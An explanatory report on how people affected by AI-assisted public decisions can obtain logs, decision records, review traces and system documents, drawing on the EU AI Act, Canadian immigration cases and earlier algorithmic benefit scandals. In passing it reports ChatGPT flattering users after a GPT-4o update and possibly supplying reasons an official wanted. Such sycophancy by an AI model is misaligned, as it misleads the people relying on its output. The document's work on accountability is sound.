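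The city began fact-finding with an independent investigator after reporters asked about the messages in December 2025. Its mayor, Kim Lund, said there was "more context than what’s available at face value". The city expected to finish in early 2026, but no outcome appears to be public.

Washington State's guidance calls for labels on AI-generated government documents. But OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that none of the city records reviewed for the story disclosed that AI had helped produce them. Lund told the reporters she didn't think labelling would ultimately be necessary, because AI was becoming so common.

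### Event logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but a log that satisfies it may contain no prompts, documents or outputs. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation using the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation using the system.

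These logs are for the provider, the organisation and the authorities that supervise them. None of the three articles gives the affected person a right to see the logs.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for tools that rank job applicants or help decide benefit claims.

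Suppose the benefits tool records that a caseworker opened a session at 10:02, uploaded a 40-page document, received a summary at 10:03 and closed the session at 10:09 without errors. An engineer could use these entries to investigate crashes or delays. The claimant could use them to prove that someone had used AI on her file, and when, but not that the summary left out a sentence.

She could argue that Article 12 requires more, because it refers to traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and nobody can trace an error in a summary that wasn't kept. The provider could answer that the purposes listed in the article concern the system as a whole, for which counts of errors may be enough. It could add that storing a second copy of everyone's medical records creates a privacy risk. That is a fair objection to copying the source file, but the log could instead record the exact version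 of each document and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The prompt and the output may exist nowhere else, so the log has to hold them in full.

The argument is for the future in any case, because these duties are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

### A record of the decision as well

Even a full log doesn't show how an official got from the AI output to the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome, but less often record the step between them: which rule someone applied, on whose authority, to what material and with what limits. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, proposes a separate record of that step, made when the decision is issued, because a reader can't tell a record written later from a rationalisation.

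Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things:

- explain why the decision-maker reached the outcome;
- see what the outcome does and doesn't establish;
- work through the decision again, or see exactly why that is impossible;
- challenge it.

From these uses Brandes derives ten questions for every record to answer, among them what the outcome depends on and how to challenge it.

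For the disability claim, such a record might state that the caseworker had to decide whether the claimant needed supervision, relied on an AI summary of her medical file, and found no such need in the summary. It would also state that this finding depends on the summary being complete. The claimant could then challenge the finding, because her own copy of the file shows that the summary was incomplete.

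Software can check whether a record has the required fields, but not whether the answers are true or specific enough to use. Brandes tested a basic format check on 164 altered versions of three invented records, with a single defect in each version. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were blank. Brandes adds further checks, but they also accept false records.

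Brandes also applied the ten questions to the existing legal form that online platforms use to report to a public EU database why they restricted someone's content. The form answers four of the questions fully, two partly and four not at all. It has no place to explain how the affected user can seek redress, although platforms must still tell the user this. Of 25 real reports, 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model coded the reports and Brandes checked its work, but there was no independent human coder.

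No organisation has yet tried the proposal on real decisions. Its most useful lesson for an affected party is that a completed form proves little by itself. Brandes cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit can't show that it is complete. An automatic software log is harder to tailor than a caseworker's own account, so the claimant can check the account against the log, although the department may control both.

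### Rerunning the prompt

If nobody kept the original summary, the claimant might ask the department to run the same prompt on the same file again. A single rerun is weak evidence, because the output varies by chance. A fair test needs a number of runs fixed in advance, a new session for each run, a record of every output, and a definition of an adverse result that is settled before anyone reads the outputs. Without these rules, either side could keep running the prompt until it got the answer it wanted.

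Suppose the department runs the prompt 20 times, and six of the summaries leave out the sentence about supervision. The best estimate of the omission rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 54%. If the true rate were 12%, six or more omissions would occur in only about 2.5% of such tests, as would six or fewer if the true rate were 54%. With 30 omissions in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%.

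The test shows that the tool is unstable, so two people with identical files could receive different summaries and perhaps different decisions. Even at the low end of the interval, about one summary in eight would omit the sentence, which should be enough to have the claim reviewed.

The test can't show what the original summary contained. The probability that this claimant's summary omitted the sentence also isn't 30%, because the refusal letter is evidence too. Suppose, for illustration, that caseworkers write that no supervision is needed in 80% of cases where the summary omits the sentence and in 10% of cases where it includes it. Out of 100 similar claims, 30 summaries would omit the sentence, and 24 of those claims would get such a letter, as would seven of the other 70. The chance that this claimant's summary omitted the sentence would then be 24 in 31, or about 77%. Nobody knows the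 real percentages, so the calculation can justify looking for the original summary but can't replace it.

Even if all 20 summaries included the sentence, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 17%. Consistent summaries also wouldn't show that the tool is accurate, since a tool that left out the sentence every time would be consistent too.

Reruns also can't show which of two conflicting answers is right, and neither can disagreement between rival models. In this case we can tell from the medical file, because it contains the sentence.

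If the original log survives, rerunning the prompt can help find the cause of an error. The department could add the legal test to the prompt and run it another 20 times. If the omissions fell from six to none, the original wording probably contributed to them, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about 2% of such comparisons. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave Fox reasons to cancel grants because it had inferred that he wanted them. Someone could test this by asking the same model a neutral question about the same projects and comparing the answers.

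These tests require the original prompt, standing instructions, documents, settings and model. Illingworth's hundred runs of a rebuilt Home Office prompt show how much summaries can vary, but the Home Office can reply that its real prompt produces different results. Suppliers also update models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and withdraw old versions. After an update, the department would be testing a different system. Twenty summaries from the new model could indicate how complete future claimants' summaries will be, but they would be poor evidence of whether this claimant's summary was complete.

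## Showing what the human did with the output

A complete log of the benefits tool could show that the summary left out the specialist's sentence about seizures. The department could admit this and still reply that a caseworker, not the tool, refused the claim. To answer that, the claimant needs a review trace, meaning evidence of what the caseworker did with the summary. It might consist of drafts, edits, notes, and the times the caseworker opened the medical file.

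### How much difference an error must make

The trace matters most for materiality, because it can help show whether the error affected the outcome. Reviewing bodies word the threshold differently. In Canada, a flaw has to be "sufficiently central or significant" to make the decision unreasonable. GAO requires a substantial chance of winning, as in Salient's protest. *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Court of Federal Claims found such a chance in February 2026. In another case the court accepted "a greater than an insubstantial chance", according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*. None of these tests requires proof that the challenger would have won.

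An unfair procedure may not be enough to overturn a decision if it made no difference to the outcome. *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach* (Singh, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which officials denied people a fair process. The court upheld the decision because what those people had wanted to say would not have changed it.

The disability claimant needs only the benefit's rules and her medical file to show that the sentence missing from the summary matters. She may also have to show that the caseworker might have decided differently if the summary had included it. If the caseworker found the sentence in the file anyway and gave it little weight, the omission did no harm, though the refusal might still be wrong for another reason.

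### The defence that a human decided

Spelled out, the department's reply is an argument:

1. A human official made the decision.
2. An official who makes a decision forms her own judgment on the evidence.
3. If she formed her own judgment, errors in the tool's output did not affect the outcome.
4. An error that did not affect the outcome is no reason to change it.
5. So an error in the tool's output is no reason to change the decision.

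The first premise is true of AI-assisted decisions by definition, at least as a matter of who signed. The fourth is what materiality amounts to, and it is mostly right. (There are exceptions. The humanities grantees could object that DOGE had no power over their grants, whatever the proper officials would have done.)

The problem is that "her own judgment" can mean two things. It may mean only that she made up her own mind. In that sense the second premise is plausible but the third is false, since a caseworker can think hard about a summary, reach her own conclusion, and be wrong because of what the summary left out. Or it may mean that she examined the evidence itself and would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. Then the third premise is true, but the second becomes a factual claim about what she did in that case, and somebody has to prove it.

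Courts often don't require the government to prove what the human did with the output. Canadian judges presume that an immigration officer reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and the officer doesn't have to mention every document. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes an applicant, Pjetracaj, who argued that the use of Chinook, the immigration department's processing software, should cancel the presumption. He lost, and there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook on his file.

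His argument had merit, but the facts of his case did not support it well. The presumption is reasonable where an official has to read a file to learn what is in it, but harder to justify where the organisation bought a tool so that officials could read less.

### The Chinook cases

The Canadian rulings on Chinook test this defence, although they are immigration cases and the tool may not be AI. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the department, IRCC, calls Chinook an Excel-based tool that displays case information more conveniently. IRCC says that Chinook uses no AI for decision-making and neither makes nor recommends decisions, but the tool does help officers prepare reasons.

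Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. A visa officer refused it, partly because his business plan forecast a first-year profit of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), he argued before the Federal Court that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

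The ruling is weaker authority on AI than it looks. Prehar (2023), in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that the government did not rebut the claim that Chinook was AI and that nobody briefed the court on how the tool works. Brown also reviewed the officer's reasons and found them defensible, rather than relying only on the fact that a human had decided.

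Afzal Raja, who owned a restaurant in Iran, wanted to open another in a small Ontario town. The officer who refused his application wrote that the company's papers did not list Raja as a director, but they did. In the Federal Court's *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Ahmed called this a minor error. The papers still didn't show how much of the company Raja owned, and the officer had other grounds for refusing. Raja also complained that the Chinook tool let officers generate notes in "a fraction of the time" a proper review would take. Ahmed replied that Raja was free to show how the tool had made his own case unfair, but had offered no evidence of any connection.

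In *Raja*, the government argued that the man challenging the decision had not shown that the tool led the officer to omit a key consideration. A log containing a summary without the sentence about seizures would be strong evidence that it did.

Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court ruled for two applicants within a week of each other in June 2023, and neither had to prove anything about the software. In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an officer had refused Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, a permit to study for an MBA. The officer's notes were largely stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. Grammond said stock sentences are acceptable if the officer has considered the facts, but he found these reasons "devoid of logic". The officer had discounted a letter promising Safarian a higher position because it didn't also promise a higher salary.

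Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so that she could run a resort on family land in northern Iran. An immigration officer called the course redundant, given her earlier studies and jobs. In *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court thought the officer had probably picked out a few facts and ticked boxes that produced stock reasons, and so had missed the point of her application. He wrote that he did not know whether Chinook, the software officers use to process applications, had caused this, but he warned that if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision "may well be unreasonable".

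Karas and Asadi conclude from these cases that a challenger must connect the tool to a concrete reviewable error, such as ignored evidence, inadequate reasons or an unfair process. That is right for someone who wants to base a challenge on the tool. But Safarian and Khosravi, like Adé, needed to show only the error, which they could find by comparing the officer's reasons with their own applications.

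The disability claimant could argue, much as Khosravi did, that the refusal ignores the most important evidence in her file. But her evidence is one sentence in 40 pages, whereas Khosravi had a whole study plan. A reviewer who presumes the caseworker read everything may assume the caseworker saw the sentence and discounted it. A review trace could defeat that presumption, but she may not be able to get one. Karas notes that applicants must show what the technology did, but the information they need is often unavailable. In one later case, a Federal Court judge told an applicant's lawyer that a judicial review hearing was not a chance to question the other side, and that the government did not have to answer his five questions.

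A missing record can also weaken the government's case. At Safarian's hearing, the government's lawyer suggested a better reason for the refusal, which was that the job Safarian had been promised seemed to involve the same duties as his current one. Grammond would not consider this reason because the officer's notes did not show that the officer had thought of it. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that the court applied the same principle in 2026.

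Even a good trace may matter little in this kind of review. In *Mehrara*, a 2024 Chinook case, the judge called an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Traces should matter more where the legal question is what actually motivated the decision-maker, as in a discrimination claim, or whether a human was meaningfully involved. Uber's lack of detail about human involvement counted against it in Amsterdam.

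### Trax: whose findings were they?

Losing bidders can check the written evaluations of their own bids, but they may not know who or what wrote them. Trax International is suing the US government over this in the Court of Federal Claims. The Army had awarded Southwest Range Services, the incumbent, a contract worth about $449.4 million to support testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Trax had bid about $420 million.

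Trax first went to GAO, which denied its protest in May. One disputed finding was a weakness in Trax's plan for taking on the existing staff. The evaluators wrote that Trax proposed to mirror the range's own organisational structure. Trax answered that its bid mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded that the weakness was a mistake. GAO held in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) that the mistake was harmless, because the official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but did not rely on it when explaining why the other bid was better. GAO's decision doesn't mention AI.

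In its lawsuit, filed in late July, Trax blames the weakness on an AI hallucination that nobody on the evaluation board checked. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* quotes the complaint as saying that the selecting official "simply adopted" the board's findings. According to Trax, the Army says this official did not use AI to evaluate the bids, but "refused to say" whether the board did. Trax argues that the record therefore does not show whether a person or a tool identified the strengths that won Southwest Range the contract. These are allegations. The Army has declined to comment on the case, and no ruling appears to be public yet.

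The Army's reported answer repeats the first premise of the defence. It is about the person who signed, but the findings came from other people, or from something they used.

The weakness may or may not have been a hallucination. Trax's bid did mention mirroring, so either a tired evaluator or a language model could have attached the remark to the wrong section. Dated notes from each evaluator, or the version history of the board's report, would probably settle the question.

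Challenging the weakness alone is unlikely to win Trax the case, although Trax says that removing it could have changed the award, given the difference in price. The evaluators credited Southwest Range with five "significant strengths" and Trax with one, and that gap would remain. Trax's argument about the strengths is potentially more important, but proof that a tool wrote them would not show that they were wrong. GAO checked some of them against the winning bid. For instance, Trax had objected to a strength for promising to keep all the existing staff, because the bid gave a figure of 97%. GAO found that this figure described an earlier contract and that the bid supported the strength. It could check this without knowing who had drafted the finding.

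That kind of check works for what the evaluators wrote down, but it is less likely to reveal a strength in Trax's bid that a tool missed and the board therefore never discussed. To find such an omission, Trax would have to compare its own bid with the tool's output. The benefits claimant has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

### How far people follow AI advice

The second premise is partly a claim about human behaviour, which psychologists can test. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each time, participants saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Four of the CVs were from equally qualified men, two white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was from an unqualified applicant,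 included to disguise the purpose of the study.

They did this four times: once without AI, once with recommendations that favoured neither group, once with moderate bias, and once with severe bias, where everyone recommended was from one racial group. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They set the moderate bias either to match what they had measured in real models or to run in the opposite direction.

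Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the group the AI favoured, up to 90% of the time. Earlier experience of hiring or AI made no difference. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening, they selected applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13% more often.

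The setting made it easy to go along with the AI. Participants had to choose three of four equally good applicants, so they had no good reason to reject one rather than another, and they lost nothing by following the recommendation. They were also not recruiters answerable for a real hire, a limitation that the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) attributes to the difficulty of getting real hiring data.

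Even experts can follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

Other research is less alarming. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. People may still have followed the advice, and the result suggests that a bad summary from a colleague could do as much harm as one from a machine. Wilson and colleagues also describe earlier findings as inconsistent on whether people amplify or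 reduce AI bias.

Together, these experiments give good reason not to assume that a human reviewer will correct the tool's errors, but they cannot show that the tool swayed a particular reviewer.

Suppose a real recruiter behaved exactly like the participants in the severe condition. Without AI, 50 out of 100 choices would favour each group. With an AI that recommends group A, 90 would favour A. At least 40 of those 90 would otherwise have gone to group B, and at most 50, because only 50 favoured B without AI. So even with the largest effect in the study, if a recruiter went along with the AI and rejected an applicant from group B, the chance that the AI changed the choice is about even, between 44% (40 in 90) and 56% (50 in 90).

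The 44% figure describes the average participant in a four-minute exercise with tied applicants, so it may not be enough even under a test that asks only for a substantial chance of a different outcome. This recruiter may ignore the recommendations or rely on them entirely. If the applicants were not tied, the recruiter might have rejected this one anyway. The average is still a sound reason to demand the trace of what the recruiter did in this case.

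### What each trace can prove

| Trace | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Draft compared with AI output | Wording or mistakes that the official copied | People also copy sentences they have checked |
| Time spent | There was no time to read the file | The official may have read it earlier or on paper |
| Source documents opened | Nobody looked at a particular document | Opening a document isn't reading it |
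| Overrides | The official was willing to disagree with the tool | Few overrides may simply mean a good tool |
| Notes made before seeing the output | What the official thought without the tool | The notes may be too thin to tell |

Copied mistakes are much stronger evidence than copied wording. If a letter repeats a false detail that exists only in the AI output, the official used the output and did not check that point. This doesn't help the disability claimant much, because the error in that case was a missing sentence, which gave the letter no false detail to repeat.

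A record of how long a file was open can show that a caseworker did not read all of it. A 40-page file with 400 words to a page has 16,000 words, which takes over an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If the caseworker had the file open for six minutes in total, she did not read all of it. But six minutes is long enough to find one letter from a specialist, so the claimant would still want to know which pages she looked at.

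The record of documents opened is most useful when the summary left something out. Suppose it shows that nobody in the department opened the specialist's letter between its arrival and the refusal. Unless there was a paper copy, the caseworker could have known the letter only through the summary, which left the sentence out. It would then be very hard to maintain the presumption that she read everything. But if the record shows that she did open the letter, that proves little in the department's favour.

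Overrides rarely help in the case at hand, because people mostly contest decisions in which the official followed the tool. Partial changes are worth looking for, since an evaluator who lowers an AI's score from 8 to 6 and notes why has shown some thought and given the bidder a specific rationale to dispute.

Notes that the official makes before seeing the output come closest to showing whether it was material, because the tool could not have influenced them. If the caseworker first wrote "supervision when cooking, see specialist" and then, after reading the summary, refused the claim for lack of any such need, the summary very probably changed her mind. If she had already decided to refuse, on grounds that stood without the summary, the claimant would do better to attack those grounds than the use of the tool. Either way, the two sides could argue from evidence rather than a presumption.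 However, a summary saves little time if the official has to study the file before seeing it, so organisations are likely to resist requiring such notes, though they might accept a short one on the points that decide the claim.

### Surveillance and box-ticking

These traces also record how staff work. A system that logs every page a caseworker opens, and for how long, could easily be used to rank caseworkers by speed, giving them a fair grievance of their own about automated management. The same record may also help a caseworker accused of rubber-stamping by showing that she read the letter. To prevent misuse, organisations should keep the trace with the case, limit it to what happened on that file, and bar managers from using it to measure productivity. But a promise not to reuse data protects staff only if it is enforced, and they have reason to be sceptical. An organisation that can't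 make a credible promise should rely on dated drafts and notes, which are less intrusive than timing every click and usually give the claimant more information.

The harder problem is that officials who must confirm that they "reviewed all the evidence" will tick the box whether or not they did, and the department will produce the tick as proof. Khosravi's refusal itself seems to have come from ticked boxes. Minimum reading times wouldn't fix this, because officials would leave files open without reading them.

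A reviewer should therefore give such declarations almost no weight and look for evidence that is tedious to fake, such as changes to a draft or a remark that only someone who had read the file could make. Grammond thought Khosravi's officer might have needed just one more sentence, explaining why a hotel course was redundant for a tour guide. Such a sentence takes a minute to write and gives the applicant something to dispute.

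Some officials will surely stop writing candid notes if they know that claimants may read them, and no rule about traces can fully prevent this. The risk is smaller if the organisation loses something by having no notes, as the Canadian government did when its lawyer tried to supply Safarian's officer with a better reason.

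## Documents about the system as a whole

Suppose the caseworker in the disability case read the summary, opened the medical file, followed the department's guidance and kept careful notes. If the guidance misstated the benefit's rules, the refusal would still be wrong, but nothing in the file would look irregular. The same would be true if the AI tool had a standing instruction to report only diagnoses and treatment. Every summary would leave out the help that people need at home, even if everything in it were accurate. To find the fault, someone would have to read the instruction or look at many cases together.

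People usually contest such faults one case at a time. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan. She was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, but the state refused her in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. It took her months to get the refusal reversed, and she wanted to give up several times. A win like hers corrects only one case, so unless somebody finds the cause, the next person with the same problem has to start again.

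System documents, such as standing instructions, test results, impact assessments and lists of known faults, are the records that can reveal the cause. The best evidence of their value comes from five older systems, none of which used generative AI.

### Arkansas care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. Assessors instead entered answers into a computer, and a formula used about 60 of those answers to place each person in a category with fixed hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her hours fell from 56 a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

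Another recipient, Ethel Jacobs, sued in federal court. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, questioned Brant Fries, whose organisation, InterRAI, had designed the formula. De Liban asked him to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation.

The software supplier had installed a version of the formula that didn't account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Fries later told the state that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of recipients. He denied that the omission was an error, and New York uses the same version.

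The fault became clear only when someone applied the formula to one woman's answers. At one point before the ruling, only nine of 196 appeals within the state's own system had succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the faults came to light only during the lawsuit, after a careful examination of the code and technical documents.

The court rulings were narrower than the discovery. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Judge Marshall (2016) ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice but rejected her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards. Seven other recipients sued in state court, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

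The most important document in *Ledgerwood* was the state's public notice of its new rules. The claimants argued that the notice had not disclosed the change of method (midpage, 2017), and the court thought they would probably win on that point. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula until it had properly adopted rules for it (Associated Press, 2018). The claimants could therefore have won that case without learning about the missing diabetes code.

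### Idaho disability budgets

Idaho built its own formula to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The formula started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on an assessment form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes. When some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

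The claimants sued in 2012. They obtained the state's records through an injunction and the lawsuit's evidence-gathering stage, in which their lawyers also questioned officials under oath. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) sets out what they learned. The state had started with 3,512 past records but used only 733 to build the formula. It had thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and others had missing data or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. Officials knew they needed to recalculate the formula every year but hadn't done so, and they hadn't checked how many people received too little.

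One manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need a bigger budget. Before the state abolished individual reconsideration, staff raised 62% of the formula's budgets that they reconsidered. That rate can't be assumed for all budgets, because people with inadequate budgets are more likely to ask for reconsideration.

The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics" and held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to prepare a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. A partial settlement, which he provisionally approved, gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods and data.

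Although the fault has been found, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair replacement, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Houston teacher scores

Houston's teachers won their challenge to the school district's rating system without finding an error in any teacher's score. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated many teachers partly on a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret even from the district.

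The most useful documents were the district's own statements. In written answers during the lawsuit, it admitted that it didn't check the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce them. It had also published a question-and-answer sheet saying it wouldn't recalculate a single teacher's result because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the rerun might change everyone else's score. Under severe restrictions, the teachers' expert saw much more of the computer code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

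In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the district argued that it had given teachers a general description of the method. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared this to a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests, and nobody could retest their urine because the samples had been destroyed. The controllers had needed more than an account of how the laboratory generally worked, and Smith held that a general description was not enough for the teachers either.

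This allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Smith rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets, since the district could stop using secret scores to dismiss people. After the parties settled in October 2017, a union statement published by the American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

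### Michigan and Australia: false debts from averaged pay

Michigan and Australia both treated uneven earnings as even, and so accused people of taking benefits they weren't owed. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay comes to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight she claimed for. The accusation is false even though the total and the division are correct. If her letter states only the amount of the debt, she has little chance of working out why the accusation is wrong.

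Michigan's system, MiDAS, began making fraud findings in October 2013, many of them with no human involved. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the system averaged people's income and could find fraud when someone failed to answer a questionnaire within ten days. Claimants sued, federal officials pressured the state, and the unemployment agency re-examined its findings from 2013 to 2015.

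That review exposed the scale of the problem. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the agency had concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings involving staff. *Inescapable AI* puts the number of people falsely accused at 40,000. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many errors they caught. But a 44% error rate is strong evidence against assuming that a decision is sound because a person was involved. In *Bauserman* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state if the agency had wrongly taken their money.

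Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. In November 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that averaged income alone could not establish that she owed a debt. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement, records that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

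The most damaging document, legal advice from December 2014, became public only afterwards. Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation, according to the July 2023 report of a royal commission, an official inquiry that can compel evidence. People who received the letters had no access to that advice. Some still won their individual cases. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against several debts based on averaging, but other people couldn't rely on his rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the department didn't appeal.

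### What to ask for when the tool is generative

The equivalent documents for a generative tool are different, but they can expose the same kinds of fault.

| Document | A fault it could expose in the disability benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | An order to report diagnoses but not the help people need |
| List of sources the tool searches | An outdated guide to the benefit's rules |
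| Record of model changes | A new version that leaves out more detail |
| Accuracy tests on the actual task | Frequent omissions from long medical files |
| Impact assessment | A risk that the department foresaw and did nothing about |
| Complaints and list of known faults | Earlier reports of the same omission |

A generative tool is easier to challenge than the Arkansas formula in one respect. Its standing instructions are usually in ordinary language, so a welfare adviser can see when they direct the tool to the wrong question, and a single paragraph of them might be enough to win a case. Bellovin warns that source code may be necessary for contesting a decision but is not sufficient. The billions of numbers inside a generative model would be almost useless to a claimant.

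A system's published instructions may not be the ones it was using when a decision was made. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. Its developer, xAI, publishes Grok's standing instructions, but it blamed the messages on an update that had activated outdated instructions for about 16 hours. A claimant therefore needs the instructions in force on the day of the decision and a record of changes to them.

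The model can also change while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to it after a few days because the update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. An official who used ChatGPT to test a draft decision while the update was live might have received more agreement than the draft deserved, and nothing in the case file would show why.

Test results are useful only if they cover the actual task and are broken down by type of case. Suppose the benefits department tests its tool on 1,000 medical files, 900 of them short and 100 longer than 30 pages. The tool's summaries omit an important need for 1% of the short files and 30% of the long ones. That is 39 faulty summaries in total, so the department can truthfully report that 96% were sound. But the claimant's file is 40 pages long, so the relevant figure for her is the 70% of long-file summaries that were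 sound.

An impact assessment can show that an organisation knew about a risk and promised to control it. A complaints list can show that the control failed, but a short list doesn't show that it worked, because problems can go unreported. British asylum caseworkers reported very few bad AI summaries, but specialists gave failing marks to more than a fifth of the summaries they checked.

### Nevada's appeals tool

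Nevada's employment agency is using generative AI in appeals, which are meant to correct mistakes in earlier decisions. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a tool run by Google reviews the hearing transcript, applies Nevada law and drafts a ruling. The agency began the rollout in 2026, at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). Its chief information officer explained that the agency had too few referees, the specialists who hear these appeals, for its backlog, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

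The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the agency had considered using the tool since summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it. Ground News's AI-written summary of that article adds that the contract required a 90% success rate and that tests on past appeals had revealed errors. Two state workers verify each draft before a referee signs it. The process can take five minutes, compared with up to several hours without the tool.

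A claimant can't learn much from a 90% target unless she knows what counts as a success. A draft might reach the same result as the original referee but misstate the evidence. She also needs to know the direction of the errors, because a tool that failed on ten of 100 test appeals would meet the target even if eight of those failures wrongly denied benefits.

Testing on past appeals is at least the right approach. Critics have sometimes relied on weaker evidence. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), for example, cites research in which AI gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. That research tested 2024 commercial products for answering lawyers' questions, so it can't show how often Google's tool misreads a Nevada hearing.

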